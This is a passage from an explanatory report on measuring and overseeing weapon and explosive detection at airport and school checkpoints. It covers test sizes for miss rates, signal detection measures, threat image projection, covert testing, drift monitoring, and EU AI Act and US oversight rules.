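Suppose a system misses a share p of the hazards in some group. The probability that it gets through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system misses nothing in n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 tests without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1%, but not that it is zero.

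A test can also allow a few misses if it is larger. These are the numbers needed for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%:

| Misses allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A good system is more likely to pass the larger tests. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of making no misses in 299 tests, but a 46% chance of making no more than three in 773. The buyer should fix the number of tests and allowed misses in advance, because a supplier who fails and keeps adding tests until the result looks acceptable will pass too often.

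Each group of images needs its own 300 tests. If only 15 of 300 test bags hold a knife beside a hat, the miss rate for that combination could still be as high as 18% even if all 15 knives are found. Five kinds of hazard in four kinds of surroundings make 20 groups, which require 6,000 scans, or about 100 hours of work at a minute per scan. An operator who can't run that many should test the groups that matter most and admit that the miss rates for the others remain uncertain.

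The tests must also be independent. Scanning ten knives 30 times each produces 300 images but reveals little about whether the software would recognise an eleventh knife. Even if it recognises all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of the knives that passengers might carry.

Most products will miss well over 1% of knives. If a system misses 30 of 300 knives, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 7% to 14%, so a difference between 30 and 36 misses is not a good reason to choose one product over another.

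### Telling skill from readiness to flag

After a change in software or training, the detection rate and the false alarm rate often rise together. Screeners may have become better at recognising hazards, or they may simply flag more bags. Signal detection measures are meant to separate the two. The most common is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. The measure d′ assumes that every image gives the screener some amount of evidence for a hazard, which follows one bell curve for harmless bags and another for dangerous ones. If the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their centres, and it stays the same when a screener only becomes more willing to flag bags.

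Equal widths are doubtful in baggage screening. Hazards vary a great deal in difficulty, from a gun seen from the side to a knife seen edge-on, and this probably widens the curve for dangerous bags. The measure d_a allows for it with a slope s, which is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(detection rate) − s × z(false alarm rate))

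With a slope of 1, d_a equals d′.

Sterchi and colleagues compared the measures in their experiment with screeners who flagged bags more readily when instructed. Ten of the 31 screeners hardly changed their behaviour, so the analysis left them out. The others gave these results for hazards they knew from training:

| | Judging as usual | Flagging more readily |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 79% | 90% |
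| False alarm rate | 9% | 25% |
| d′ | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| A′ | 0.916 | 0.899 |
| d_a with a slope of 0.6 | 2.03 | 2.08 |

The instruction should not have made anyone less skilled, yet d′ and A′ both fell, and only d_a stayed roughly constant. A′ estimates performance across all thresholds from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Researchers sometimes use it to avoid assuming bell-curve distributions, but its formula also relies on assumptions.

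In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision, which let the researchers estimate the slope directly. The slope averaged 0.54, with a median of 0.50. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with a slope of 0.5 as well as d′.

Several earlier studies also found slopes near 0.6, but the debate remains open because one implied a slope above 1 and a few found no change in d′ when hazards became rarer. The slope may also approach 1 when a task is very hard or the screeners are inexperienced.

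The choice of sensitivity measure can change a conclusion. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, the aid hardly changed the screeners' d′. But with a slope of 0.5, the estimated detection and false alarm rates give a d_a of about 1.88 without the aid and 2.11 with it, so the aid may have helped trained screeners distinguish hazards from harmless objects.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by measuring several pairs of rates instead of one. This is easy for a machine, because a tester can apply every possible threshold to the same stored scores, but human reviewers have to give confidence ratings. The report should still include the rates themselves, since d′ and d_a alone don't show how many knives get through.

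### Threat image projection, step by step

A laboratory test with a hazard in half of the images overstates reviewers' detection rate, because people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a test with 300 hazards needs 15,000 images, or 25 hours of viewing at six seconds each. Threat image projection avoids most of this extra viewing time by inserting hazards into images of passengers' bags that reviewers are already screening.

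Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. The airport kept two libraries of about 1,000 hazard images, one for each type of scanner. Bombs made up at least 60%, and the rest were guns, knives and other items. Each item appeared from four angles.
2. The system picked about 2.9% of passengers' bags and inserted a hazard at a random position in the scan.
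3. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the system immediately revealed whether it had inserted one.
4. If it had, the screener examined the bag again without the inserted image. If it had not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.
5. The system recorded each inserted hazard as found or missed.

Airports often add up each screener's results over six months. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, so it matters whether the scores reflect skill or luck.

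Buser and colleagues examined 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them. To do so, they divided each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

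new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is the factor by which the number of images grows. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about a person's job require at least 0.8. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for 0.7 and 159 for 0.8. By the last half-year, these numbers had risen to 189 and 324, and 82% of the screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8.

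This was probably because average scores had risen towards 90%, which left little room for differences. Screeners may have improved or grown used to the stored images, but the data can't separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

A screener's score is even less reliable for a single type of hazard. A screener saw 345 inserted images in an average half-year. If 15% of them showed knives, the screener saw about 52 knife images, far too few for a reliable individual score. An airport can still combine the results of all its screeners to learn which knives they tend to miss.

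A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of about 1,190 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%.

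This is good evidence that the scores distinguish stronger from weaker screeners, but not that they measure absolute detection rates. Screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real knives. In an earlier study, screeners had judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

The system also provides little information about false alarms. It counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were correct because the bags held forbidden liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out.

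The scanners in the study had no automated detection, so the study's results may not carry over to screeners who work with APIDS software. If the system inserts a knife after the software has analysed the scan, the knife will be unmarked, and the score will measure how well people find what the software misses. If the software analyses the scan with the knife already in it, the score can measure the software and the screener together. Under alarm-only review, the operator also needs to know whether screeners are shown inserted knives that the software fails to flag, because they would never see a real knife that it had missed.

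### Covert tests

In a covert test, a person carries a real or imitation hazard through screening without the staff knowing. Unlike an inserted image, the item passes through the scanner, the software, the reviewer and the hand search. A school can run a similar drill in which a staged alert goes out, reviewers cancel it, and observers record who still acts on it. The police must know about the drill in advance.

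At the airport in the 2025 study, a quality control team chose the items and hiding places, rated the difficulty of each test and discussed the result with the screeners. Other things being equal, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun. Overall detection rates therefore depend on the mix of items, and two airports can't compare their rates unless they used similar mixes.

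Covert tests are too rare to judge individual screeners. The airport carried out about 300 a year at its X-ray positions, and each tested screener had only two or three in four years. For the checkpoint as a whole, 300 tests with a 79% detection rate give a 95% range of about 74% to 84%. That is precise enough to notice a serious decline, but not to check how well the checkpoint detects each kind of knife.

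Buser and colleagues also give a psychological reason to keep covert tests. When the system reports that a suspicious object was not an inserted image, a screener may assume that the bag is safe. Regular tests with real items remind screeners that the bag might still be dangerous.

Governments rarely publish the results of covert tests. The best-known American figure was leaked in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. If those attempts were a fair sample, the true detection rate would be between about 1% and 12%. They probably were not, because such testers know the procedures and look for weak points, and some of them hid items on their bodies. The figure is therefore a better guide to how often checkpoints stop a prepared attacker than to how often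 they find a typical knife in a bag.

### Watching a system in use

A system that passed its tests can get worse without any change to its software, because passengers pack differently in winter, scanners age, and new kinds of knife come on the market. The easiest warning sign to track is the alarm rate. If a checkpoint screens 50,000 bags a week and 5% raise an alarm, the weekly total should vary by chance only within about 100 of 2,500, so a jump to 2,800 deserves an investigation.

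A steady alarm rate doesn't show that the system still finds knives. With one knife in 10,000 bags, five knives reach the scanner in an average week. If the software stopped recognising knives, the weekly total would drop by four or five alarms, which nobody would notice.

Staff need to send known hazards through the scanner to check whether detection has worsened. Suppose they pick 20 bags at random each morning from a large stock of test bags containing hazards, and the system normally flags 90% of such bags. If staff investigated whenever the system flagged 14 or fewer, they would catch a drop in the detection rate to 60% on 87% of mornings. If the rate were still 90%, they would get a false warning on about one morning in 90. The stock should include difficult bags, and staff should record the scores as well as the alarms, because scores can fall before the system misses a hazard.

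Such checks are harder for explosives than for knives, because an airport can use real knives but would not want large amounts of real explosives on site. Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, describe harmless copies that match real explosives in density and in how they absorb X-rays. The copies set off alarms in almost all cases on a wide range of equipment and should last at least four years. They are suitable for checking that the equipment still works, but poorly suited to detecting a slight decline in its performance, because they nearly always trigger an alarm.

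The operator should repeat its tests after every change of software, threshold or scanner, rather than rely on the supplier to do so. Some suppliers told CASRA in 2023 that they test their software with prohibited items after installing it, while others were confident enough to skip this step.

### European performance standards and their secrets

Europe's framework regulation on aviation security (Regulation 300/2008) and the more detailed regulation of 2015 set minimum performance requirements for security equipment. Laboratories test products against these requirements, as they did before the APIDS approvals of April 2026.

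The detection rates that a product must reach are secret. The Commission sends them to national authorities in a decision that it does not publish. ECAC's public list gives the standard that a product has met, but not how many knives the product missed in the test or which knives the laboratory used.

There is a good reason for this secrecy. Somebody who knew that a product often misses a certain type of blade could choose that blade. Vahčič and colleagues withhold the exact properties of their copies for similar reasons. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the standard is strict enough. A certificate also can't show how well the software will work with an airport's own screeners. An airport should ask its national authority what it may see in confidence, and test the software and screeners together whatever the answer.

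### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 deals with the people who supervise them. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
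- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Letting screeners override a detection aid can reduce detection. In the 2022 experiment with bombs in electronics, screeners who could dismiss the aid's marks found fewer bombs than the aid had marked. An operator might avoid this and still comply with Article 14 by letting screeners add alarms freely but requiring a hand search, or a second person's agreement, before anyone cancels one. People would still control the outcome, but whether a regulator would accept this as sufficient oversight is untested.

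Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. In Staufer and colleagues' study, detailed information about APIDS software did not help screeners explain its suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to an uneven division of responsibility between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters at a checkpoint because a supplier can design a clear display, but the airport decides how many images a screener must view per minute.

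Lawmakers have postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 102 to 110, including the link to aviation security | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
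| Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Annex III does not list weapon detection, so a camera system that only detects guns in a European school may never be subject to Article 14. A system that also identifies people by their faces at a distance probably will be. At least two competent people would then have to confirm an identification before the school acted on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

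### The separate route to airport scanners

Even in August 2028, Article 14 will not apply directly to baggage scanners. Regulation 300/2008 is in Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few articles to high-risk systems covered by that section, and Article 14 is not one of them.

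The Act applies to airport security through *Article 102* instead, which adds a sentence to Regulation 300/2008. That sentence requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment with AI. Those requirements include human oversight, risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy.

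This duty falls on the Commission, not on airports or suppliers, and "take into account" is weaker than "comply with". An airport that installs APIDS software today must follow the existing aviation security rules, including the rule that a screener resolves the software's alarms. New duties on automation bias or record-keeping will apply to the airport only once the Commission writes them into those rules.

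The parallel provisions for aircraft safety cover only AI systems that are "safety components", but Article 102, which covers security equipment, has no such limit. The Commission must therefore consider the requirements for APIDS software whether or not the software counts as high-risk.

It is still unclear whether screening software counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must require an independent body to assess the product. Software that finds knives plausibly has a safety function, since its purpose is to prevent harm to people. It is less clear whether the European testing of security equipment counts as the required assessment. The draft also treats missed detections, false alarms and gradual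 decline as possible failures of a system, and operators should measure all three.

### Practice in the United States

Vahčič and colleagues note that in the United States, too, specialist centres test explosives detection equipment before airports use it. The main difference is who is responsible afterwards. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a federal agency, sets the requirements, buys most of the equipment and employs the screeners at most airports. It can therefore change the software, training and procedure together. It also largely sets its own standards, which makes covert tests by outsiders more important. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security runs such tests, but publishes only general findings and keeps the failure rates classified.

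No federal law matches Article 14. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directed federal agencies to test AI that seriously affects safety or rights before using it, to monitor it and to provide suitable human oversight. Such instructions can bind the TSA, but not a school district or its camera supplier.

American schools have the least protection. No federal agency has to approve a weapon detection system before a school buys it, and the FTC acted against Evolv's advertising only after the scanners were in use. A district can make up for some of this in its contract. It could require a trial with its own cameras, staged objects and reviewers, set limits on the number of misses and false alarms in advance, and keep the right to cancel if the system fails a later drill.
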